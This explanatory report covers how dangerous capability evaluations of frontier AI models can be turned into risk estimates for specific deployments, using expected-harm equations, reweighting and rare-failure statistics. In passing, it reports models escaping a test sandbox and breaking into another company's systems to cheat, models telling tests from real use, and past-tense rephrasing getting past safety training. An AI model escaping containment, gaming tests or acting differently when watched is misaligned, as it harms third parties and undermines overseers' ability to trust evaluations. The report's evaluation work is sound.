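# Turning dangerous capability findings about frontier AI models into risk estimates for specific deployments

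## What dangerous capability evaluations measure and what a deployment needs to know

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers test them for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR also run tests. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests, usually called dangerous capability evaluations, when they decide whether to release a model and with what protections.

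An organisation that wants to use one of these models needs to know the risk in its own setting. A hospital that plans to let a model answer questions about drug doses, for example, needs to know how likely a patient is to come to harm there, given its staff, records and checks. The test was not run in that hospital, so there is a large gap between the test result and an estimate of that likelihood, and most of the information needed to close it has to come from outside the test.

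### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. Their methods, called elicitation, include writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it attempt the task many times and sometimes training it further. One such evaluation is the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into through a series of steps. The result is a rough estimate of the most the model can do, and the true limit may be higher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that evaluators often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will.

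A propensity evaluation tests how often a model does something undesired when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 tendencies, including answering like an expert without the necessary information. An evaluator can test for this by giving the model a passage and a question that the passage does not answer, then counting how often it answers anyway. A model may be able to reply that the information is missing and still not do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. These instruments are still new, and when Romero and colleagues had a second model re-rate their test items without seeing the intended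 range of correct behaviour, it reproduced that range exactly for only 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing what one group achieves with the model to what another achieves with only the internet. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. This ratio means little without the unaided success rate. If 1 in 10 people succeed unaided, about 1 in 3 succeed with the model, but if 1 in 100 succeed unaided, fewer than 1 in 20 do with the model. The result also doesn't carry over to the next step, which is doing the laboratory work. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which tested models from mid-2025,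 researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work.

### Capability thresholds and risk estimates

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Most of these frameworks use if-then commitments, in which the company applies certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI and its competitors. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", with no number of attacks or sum of money specified. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to describing risk because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe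 scale", but it gives no figure either. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Older industries use risk thresholds, which limit how often a particular harm may happen. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

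AI developers have understandable reasons for not working this way. A company can measure capability in its own laboratory before release, but it cannot measure there how many criminals will try to use the model or how carefully a hospital will check its output, and there is little data on past harm. There is also a real argument for capability thresholds. If a model cannot carry out a harmful task even under strong elicitation, it adds little to that risk in any deployment, and nobody needs to study the deployments one by one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still allows this kind of reasoning about sabotage by AI systems, where the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

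The argument stops working once models pass the tests. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined Anthropic's case that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Most of the autonomy tests no longer distinguished between strong models, so Anthropic based its judgement of capability, "and therefore their risk determination", mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey was thin evidence of capability, and Anthropic used the capability judgement in place of a judgement about risk.

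In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object to substituting capability findings for risk estimates, because capabilities are "only the source of risk". Similarly, a high-voltage cable carries the same current behind a fence as across a playground, but is far more likely to kill someone in the playground. For AI, Murray and colleagues say that capability findings leave out the behaviour of attackers, the particular targets and the precise path from the model's output to the harm.

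Thresholds also give companies a reason not to declare them crossed, because crossing one can trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The new version requires regular Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk, considering capabilities, threats and protections together. These reports are closer to what a deployer needs, but they rate risk in words, which a deployer cannot multiply by a number of patients. Anthropic rated the overall risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August 2026 it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

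Other companies remain closer to the original design. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the "High" threshold, is still the foundation of its risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave that framework 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable, but the "tracked capability levels" tier it added in April 2026 again sorts models by capability.

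### The quantity a deployment needs

A deployment here means one model in one setting, with its own users, software, permissions, safeguards and volume of use. Its owner needs to know the probability that a named harm will occur in that deployment within a named period. An example is the chance that a wrong dose from a pharmacy assistant injures at least one patient in the assistant's first twelve months. At the end of that period, someone can check whether such an injury occurred. "The model may give unsafe medical advice" is not such an estimate, because it gives no probability or period.

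The basic equation behind such a number is short:

**expected harm = number of attempts or uses × probability of harm per attempt × size of harm**

In symbols, E[H] = N × p × h. The expected number of harmful events is N × p. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful event in the period is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small.

Anterola and colleagues apply the equation to each route by which harm could occur and add up the results. They then subtract the baseline risk, which is the same sum for a world without the model. The difference is the marginal risk, the risk that the model adds. A model can change any of the equation's three terms by bringing in more attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more damaging.

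| Term | What an evaluation contributes | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or uses (N) | Nothing | Volume of ordinary use; number of people who would try to do harm |
| Probability of harm per attempt (p) | Whether a harmful step is possible; a rate on test cases; a change in success for trial participants | The deployment's own cases, users, tools and safeguards; every later step between output and harm |
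| Size of harm (h) | Almost nothing | Who or what is exposed, and how badly |
| Baseline | The control group's result, in an uplift study | How often the harm happens without the model |

Capability evaluations only partly help estimate even the middle term. For their cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues use results from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They call these results the best public proxy available, but not a direct estimate of how often real cybercrime succeeds. The values they put into the equation are their own illustrative assumptions.

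### Failure and misuse

A deployment can lead to harm in two main ways, which a risk estimate has to treat separately because they need different data. The model can fail, by making an error or acting against its user's wishes, or it can be misused, by helping a person who sets out to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, makes a similar distinction between malfunctions and malicious use. Misuse does not imply failure, because a model that obediently helps a criminal is working as its user intended, as CSIS points out. Nor does failure imply misuse, since a model can break its instructions without endangering anyone.

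For failures, N is the ordinary workload, which an organisation can get from its logs. The probability p is an average over that workload, so the organisation can estimate it from a random sample of real cases. The baseline is the rate at which staff make the same mistakes unaided.

For misuse, N is the number of people who would try, which is mostly unknown and may rise as models improve. Averaging over requests also gives the wrong p, because attackers look for the request that works. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. A 99.9% refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse someone who keeps rephrasing. The risk also depends on who is asking. CSIS observes that a model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone but does not supply centrifuges. The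 same explanation is therefore far more useful to a state programme than to a novice.

Some events don't fit neatly into either category. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This was a failure because no person had asked for it, but it required an attacker's skills. Capability results are therefore also relevant to failure in deployments where a model acts on its own.

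### One finding in two settings

Suppose a propensity evaluation finds that a model makes up an answer 2% of the time when a file lacks the fact needed to answer a question. A hospital pharmacy and a bank both plan to use the model. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Hospital pharmacy | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per year | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Share where the file lacks the fact | 10% | 30% |
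| Made-up answers, at 2% | 100 | 2,400 |
| Share that staff fail to catch | 5% | 50% |
| Made-up answers that get through | 5 | 1,200 |
| Consequence of each | 1 in 10 injures a patient | $80 to put right |
| Expected harm per year | 0.5 injuries | $96,000 |

The bank is almost certain to have a loss, but it may well decide that the loss is tolerable. The hospital's expected number of injuries is 0.5 a year, which means a 39% chance of at least one. If pharmacists stopped checking the answers, the expected number would rise to ten, even though the evaluation result would still be 2%. Neither column subtracts the baseline, which is the mistakes staff would have made without the model, and subtracting it could change the hospital's decision.

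Only the 2% came from the evaluation, and there is good reason to doubt it would hold in either place. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A hospital that adjusted its assistant's tone could raise its own p in the same way without seeing any sign of it in the published scores. In a separate medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results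 weaker evidence of how they will behave once deployed.

Ziosi and colleagues write that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk" and that there is little guidance on how to feed them into a risk model. They say it is an open problem how far capability assessments can inform decisions about risk at all. One difficulty is that most assessments test a model in isolation, while a hospital will connect it to patient records and other software, and busy people will use it.

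## Describing the deployment and reweighting test results to match it

To work out how far a test result applies to a hospital pharmacy, an analyst needs a written description of what the pharmacy will do with the model. The analyst can then compare that description with the test and correct for some of the differences.

### Writing the deployment down

Makers of self-driving cars already write descriptions of this kind, called operational design domains. These list the conditions in which an automated system should work properly, such as road types, weather and time of day. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to general-purpose AI models. She argued that such a model has too many possible applications for anyone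 to assess its risk in general. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying generic vehicles.

Khlaaf's version records the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected and the assets at stake. Assessors then look for hazards in each combination of these. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency now applies the concept to any AI-based system, and adds that these descriptions are always approximations of real conditions.

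A workplace is harder to describe than weather conditions, which an engineer can list without interviewing anyone. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process called context specification, which starts with the people who will use the system, be accountable for it or be affected by its results. It combines documents and logs with interviews, because written policies rarely cover informal workarounds or time pressure. This produces a short document called the Context Brief.

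Holmes and colleagues use the example of an invented railway that wants an AI system to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. Officially, staff can accept or override each ranking, but the brief records that they are short of time and tend to trust the system's top choice. It also lists unknowns, including how often staff override rankings and whether anyone records the overrides. A risk estimate needs the override rate because that rate determines how many bad rankings become bad hires. Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried the process in a real organisation, and they acknowledge that many organisations lack the documents and skills it requires.

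The table below adapts Khlaaf's fields and those of Holmes and colleagues for producing a probability, which neither set out to do. It uses the hospital pharmacy from the earlier example. Each field affects at least one term in the equation for expected harm, N × p × h.

| Field | Pharmacy example | Why it changes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Hospital care | Determines which errors can injure someone |
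| Tasks | Dose questions, interaction checks, file summaries | Failure rates differ by task, so the mix affects p |
| Users' skill and intent | Pharmacists and nurses, all logged in by name | Skilled users catch more errors; hostile users look for the request that works |
| Scaffold | Search over patient records, no memory between sessions | Tools and repeated tries change what the model can do and how it fails |
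| Permissions | Can read records, cannot place orders | If a model can act on its own error, harm may occur before anyone reads the output |
| Safeguards | A pharmacist approves every dose | Some errors never reach a patient |
| Volume | 50,000 questions a year | Gives N |
| People exposed | Inpatients, including small children | Affects h, since the same overdose is more dangerous to a child |

Volume is easy to overlook because a list of incidents looks informative without it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the crash reports that US regulators collect from operators of automated cars. A company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so the number of reports is weak evidence of whose cars are safer. A study of Waymo's driverless cars instead related crashes to 7.14 million miles of driving, but its comparison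 with human drivers still depended on whether the humans had driven in similar places and conditions.

To calculate anything from a list of conditions, the analyst needs to know how common each one is, so Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds a probability to every condition in the domain. For the pharmacy, this means recording that, say, 70% of questions are about doses and 5% concern children.

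### Carrying a result from one population to another

Wiesbrock shows why the shares matter with a system that tells cats from dogs and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, and either could have got 90.7% by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the German ratio.

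The testers' problem is one of external validity, which is the extent to which a finding holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. Researchers usually discuss it by listing things that might go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, say that researchers tend to leave their assumptions unstated, and want them to state what would have to be true for a result to carry over. They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from the original experiment, observations of the new population and stated assumptions about how the two populations differ.

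In the simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age in the same way in both cities, the researchers can estimate its effect in New York without a second trial. They average the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighting each group by its share of New York's population.

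The same calculation works for a model's failure rate. An analyst divides the cases into strata, which are groups of similar cases such as "dose question from a nurse", and calculates:

**deployment rate = sum over strata of (rate measured in the stratum × the stratum's share of the deployment)**

This reweighting formula assumes that the rate within each stratum is the same in the deployment as in the test, and that the test included every stratum that occurs in the deployment. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses both assumptions in its method for scoring language models on a deployment's mix of cases. An analyst can check coverage by comparing the list of strata in the deployment with the list in the test. Checking whether the rates match requires grading a sample of cases from the deployment, because test data alone cannot show this.

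Reweighting can change a result greatly. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested language models at spotting money laundering, using a small test set that kept all the illicit cases and only a sample of the legitimate ones. On this set, 32.8% of the cases that GPT-OSS-20B flagged were illicit. In the full data only 0.12% of cases are illicit, and weighting the results to match reduced the share of correct flags to 0.118%, slightly worse than picking cases at random. The model still caught 79.2% of the illicit cases, because that rate is calculated only from illicit cases and doesn't depend on the mix. The weighting also changed which model came first on a combined score, although the new leader scored only 0.25% on it.

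### Choosing a way to calculate it

Applying the formula directly is called post-stratification. It suits a deployment with a few strata, when the share of each is known and each has plenty of test cases. It is also the easiest method to explain to a hospital board, since its members can check the sum by hand.

Importance weighting gives each test case a weight equal to how common that kind of case is in the deployment divided by how common it is in the test. With a few clear strata, this gives the same answer as post-stratification. It is more useful when an organisation has a log of real requests that don't fall into neat categories. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which is about consumer panels simulated by language models, describes a practical way to do this, which is to train a classifier to tell test cases from deployment cases. If the classifier gives a test case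 a probability e of coming from the test, its weight is (1 − e)/e, so test cases that look like deployment cases count for more. The weights can't correct for differences that the classifier's features don't capture.

Both methods work poorly when there are many strata. Eight tasks, four user groups and five languages make 160 strata, so a test of 2,000 cases would have about 12 in each. Pollsters have the same problem when they estimate opinion in small districts, and they often use multilevel regression with post-stratification. They fit a statistical model that predicts the answer from all the characteristics together, then average its predictions, weighting each group by its true size. For groups with little data, the model relies more on data from similar groups. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) notes that this allows more variables and combinations of variables than ordinary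 weighting.

The borrowing can also introduce errors. If nurses' questions in Polish are unusually difficult for the model, a regression fitted to few such cases will pull the estimated failure rate on them towards the average. Some other survey methods are "doubly robust", meaning they give the right answer if either the weights or the regression is right. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reports that nobody has shown this for multilevel regression with post-stratification. The method also still relies on the assumption about rates within strata. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) describes the polling version of this assumption as untestable.

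These methods all require data on how characteristics combine in the deployment, but organisations often know only the separate totals. Suppose a model fails on 5% of multi-step tasks from novices, 0.5% of multi-step tasks from experts and 0.1% of everything else. The logs show that 60% of tasks are multi-step and 30% come from novices, but not how many fall into both groups. If novices never request multi-step tasks, the overall failure rate is 0.34%. If all their tasks are multi-step, it is 1.69%. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) recommends reporting such a range instead of guessing the overlap, and found the ranges narrow enough to be useful in two polling examples. Here the upper bound is about five times the lower, so counting the overlap would be worthwhile.

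A more basic obstacle is that developers often publish only an overall score, without the rates for each stratum. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation it looked for. It argues that a single score hides the level of detail at which claims about a model are defensible. A deployer with only an overall score cannot reweight it, and would have to get the breakdown from the developer or rerun the test.

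### The loss of precision

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 cases, of which 10% are agentic (the model acts through tools over several steps). In the deployment, 60% of cases are agentic. Each agentic test case therefore gets a weight of 60/10 = 6, and each of the others gets 40/90 ≈ 0.44. The result depends heavily on the 10,000 agentic cases, so chance affects it more than it would if all 100,000 cases had equal weight.

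The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of cases drawn at random from the deployment that would give the same precision:

**effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)**

The weights add up to 100,000, and their squares add up to 10,000 × 36 + 90,000 × 0.198, or about 377,800. The reweighted test therefore has an effective sample size of 100,000² / 377,800, or about 26,500, which is roughly a quarter of its actual size.

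That figure comes from a rule of thumb that assumes results vary equally in both strata. If the model fails on 1% of agentic cases and 0.1% of the others, the test average is 0.19% and the deployment rate is 0.64%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the 0.64% comes from the agentic cases. A direct calculation gives a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, the same as a random sample of about 17,800 deployment cases would give. The rule of thumb therefore overestimates the equivalent sample size here, as it usually will when failures are concentrated in the stratum that is underrepresented in the test.

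*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* suggests going ahead if the effective sample is more than 10% of the nominal one, taking care between 1% and 10%, and giving up below 1%. The example easily clears the 10% threshold. But a sample can clear it and still be too small, since 10% of a small test may contain no failures.

Similar test cases reduce the effective sample size further. Test writers often create many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If the 100,000 cases came from such templates, the effective sample size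 would fall from 26,500 to about 7,800.

Planning for the deployment before testing reduces the number of test cases needed for a given precision. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a rule for dividing test cases among strata in proportion to each stratum's share multiplied by how much its results vary. In the example, about 82,500 of the 100,000 cases would be agentic, and the standard error would fall from 0.06 to 0.023 percentage points. A developer with thousands of customers can't do this for each of them, but a large hospital group or a regulator could do it for its own setting.

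### What reweighting cannot repair

If the test left out a stratum, the formula has no rate to use for it. Kaur describes an extreme case, in which a model fails only on a kind of request that makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the deployment. A perfect test score would then put no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur also compared two widely used safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. However, the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came mostly from ordinary users, so, as Kaur says, the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks.

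The effective sample size doesn't reveal a missing stratum, because cases that aren't in the test can't receive large weights. To find gaps, an analyst has to start from the deployment's workload and check whether the test covered each part of it. Even a small gap matters when failures are rare. If the test missed 5% of the workload and nothing is known about the failure rate there, the overall rate could be up to five percentage points higher than estimated, a much larger figure than the 0.64% estimate in the agentic example.

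Differences that nobody recorded are harder to find. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that age still affects the response to treatment, but the researchers have recorded only language skill, which tends to increase with age. Language skill differs between Los Angeles and New York. If this is because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the result needs no adjustment. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the result does need adjusting, and the recorded data fit both explanations. Similarly, a stratum labelled "dose question" could hide the fact that the test questions are about healthy adults while the hospital's are about premature babies. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite a case in which systems for detecting pneumonia on X-rays performed differently from one hospital to another, partly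 because they could pick up clues specific to a hospital. Finer strata can expose such differences, but they leave fewer cases in each stratum.

People also change their behaviour once they have the tool. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple weighted average is wrong if the treatment changes the variable that defines the strata. The shares then have to describe the population after the treatment. A pharmacy that weights its results by last year's questions to its pharmacists is using the mix from before the assistant existed. With an assistant available, nurses may ask more questions, give less background or stop doing simple calculations themselves. Mukundan and colleagues note that past conversations cannot determine future ones, because what people type depends partly on the model's replies and on the interface. The same limit applies to replaying logged conversations with a new model.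 A short pilot would let the pharmacy count the new mix, though habits may keep changing after it ends.

The way people use a model can also eliminate the benefit its test results suggest. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Participants with a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some participants left out information, and some didn't follow good advice. Reweighting the models' solo results could not have predicted this, because those tests didn't involve users.

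Finally, test authors often choose cases because they are difficult. Easy questions don't distinguish between strong models, and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, look for prompts that break it. In principle, evaluators can stratify on difficulty like any other variable. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) lost some questions while rewriting a benchmark in different writing styles, and stratified on difficulty to restore the original balance of easy and hard ones. That worked because the researchers knew the original balance, but a hospital doesn't know where its questions would fall on a benchmark's scale of difficulty. One physician-led red-teaming study that Mukundan and colleagues cite rated between 5% and 13% of chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions as unsafe, depending on the chatbot, but these rates don't show how often patients get unsafe answers in routine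 use.

Feedback from real users is biased because users choose what to report, and they mostly respond when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed model that gave good answers 34% of the time according to user feedback, but 83% of the time after correction. Post-stratifying by type of request removes only part of the bias, because dissatisfied users are still more likely to respond within each type.

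### How far a claim extends

Several publications from 2026 conclude that a test result should state the population it applies to. Lin and colleagues call the range of conditions "part of the claim itself", so a crash rate is incomplete unless it specifies the roads and weather it covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that each trial should name the people, tasks, organisations and AI system its findings are meant to cover, and the evidence needed to apply them more widely. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require a statement of similar limits, including languages, tools and model versions.

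*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. In tests of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Even the wider population may have little in common with the questions a model would receive in a pharmacy. Model rankings also vary between benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

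Pearl and Bareinboim argue that a result can extend beyond its sample if someone states the assumptions that allow it, which other people can then dispute. This is more useful than limiting every claim to the population sampled, which would make testing pointless because every deployment is new in some way. For example, a hospital can defend the assumption that a model misreads tables equally often in two similar wards, but it would have a harder time defending the assumption that nurses will phrase their questions like those in a benchmark.

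Reweighting also deals with only one step between a test and a harm. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a chain of sound studies can still fail to support its conclusion if what one study establishes is not what the next one starts from. In his example from legal research, a benchmark result and a study of a deployment are each sound but don't connect in this way. The pharmacy could make the same mistake by correctly reweighting the model's rate of made-up answers, then multiplying it by the share of errors that pharmacists missed in a published study. If the errors in that study were misprinted labels, the result would not be a sound estimate of how often the model's made-up answers get past the pharmacy's own pharmacists.

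## How rare a failure a test can detect or forecast

An analyst needs some failures to reweight a failure rate. For the most serious harms, a test often produces none, even when its cases closely match the deployment. Suppose the pharmacy assistant answers 3,000 representative questions without giving a dangerous answer. Its failure rate might be zero, or it might be too low to show up in 3,000 questions but high enough to hurt someone in a year's use.

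### No failures in n cases

If a model fails at rate p and the cases are independent, the probability that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small drug trials:

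**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of 3,000 cases with no failures is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 500 failures in 500,000 uses.

Medicine has relied on the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation had no complications. Drug regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

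By the same rule, an organisation needs about 3N test cases with no failures to be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in N uses. The pharmacy gets 50,000 questions a year, so it would need 150,000 such cases for a year of use, equal to three years of its own questions.

If the test produces failures, the analyst can use the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which reduces to the formula above when there are none. One failure in 3,000 cases raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The analyst also has to know what counts as a case. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful,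 so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

Similar test items also weaken the bound. Clustering like that in the earlier example, which divided the sample size by 3.4, would raise the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends reporting both the exact interval and an interval from a statistical model of the clustering.

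An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the bound out of caution can lead to worse decisions. For example, a hospital that compares the upper bound on an AI assistant's error rate with the measured error rate of its staff may reject the assistant even though the staff make more mistakes. Winkler and his colleagues recommend starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is already known about the rate, and updating it with the test result. A hospital could base its prior on earlier versions of the model.

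Even priors meant to be neutral give different estimates. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, 3,000 cases without a failure imply an expected 167 failures in 500,000 uses. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, implies 83. The upper bound implies 500, so the hospital's choice of method can change the answer sixfold with the same data.

### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

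Kaur measures the evidence in a clean test with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Suppose a risky model fails at rate p and an acceptable one fails half as often. After n clean cases:

**likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n**

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio close to 1 leaves them almost unchanged. The table applies Kaur's formula to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, for someone who initially considers the two models equally likely.

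| Failure rate of the risky model | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability that the model is risky, starting from 50% | Chance that a risky model passes cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.974 | 49.3% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 99.5% |

A test run with no failures is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000, because a model with the lower rate would very probably pass, just as a safe model would. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. Benchmarks work well for common harms but badly for rare ones, and a developer can calculate before running a test whether a harm is common enough for it to detect.

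Kaur also compares a risky model with one that fails half as often, and calculates how high the risky model's failure rate must be for a clean test to be informative. The criterion is that a test with no failures should at least halve the odds that the tested model is the risky one. For 100,000 independent prompts, which Kaur treats as the feasible limit, the lowest such rate is ln 2 ÷ (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. Comparing the risky model with one that never fails would only lower this rate to 0.7 in 100,000.

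Halving the odds that a model is unsafe is a weak standard when the potential harm is serious. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds need to fall a hundredfold. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts without a harmful response at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000.

For rare harms, a failure is much more informative than a clean run. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the model is risky, while a clean run lowers them by about 0.3%.

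Red-teaming by skilled attackers can provide evidence of safety faster than testing a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, that single result is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because the attackers choose each prompt after seeing the last reply. To measure the 90% success rate, evaluators have to try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish red-teaming success rates against them.

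### Forecasting from queries that nearly fail

Pass-or-fail scoring discards information about rare failures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows a particular behaviour. Two queries that both passed a test might have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 500 and 1 in a billion. Evaluators can tell them apart by sampling many answers to each. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, evaluators can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

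Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities. A deployment contains far more queries than a test, so it will probably include some riskier than any in the test. To forecast how risky the worst of them will be, Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the highest elicitation probability in a deployment of n queries.

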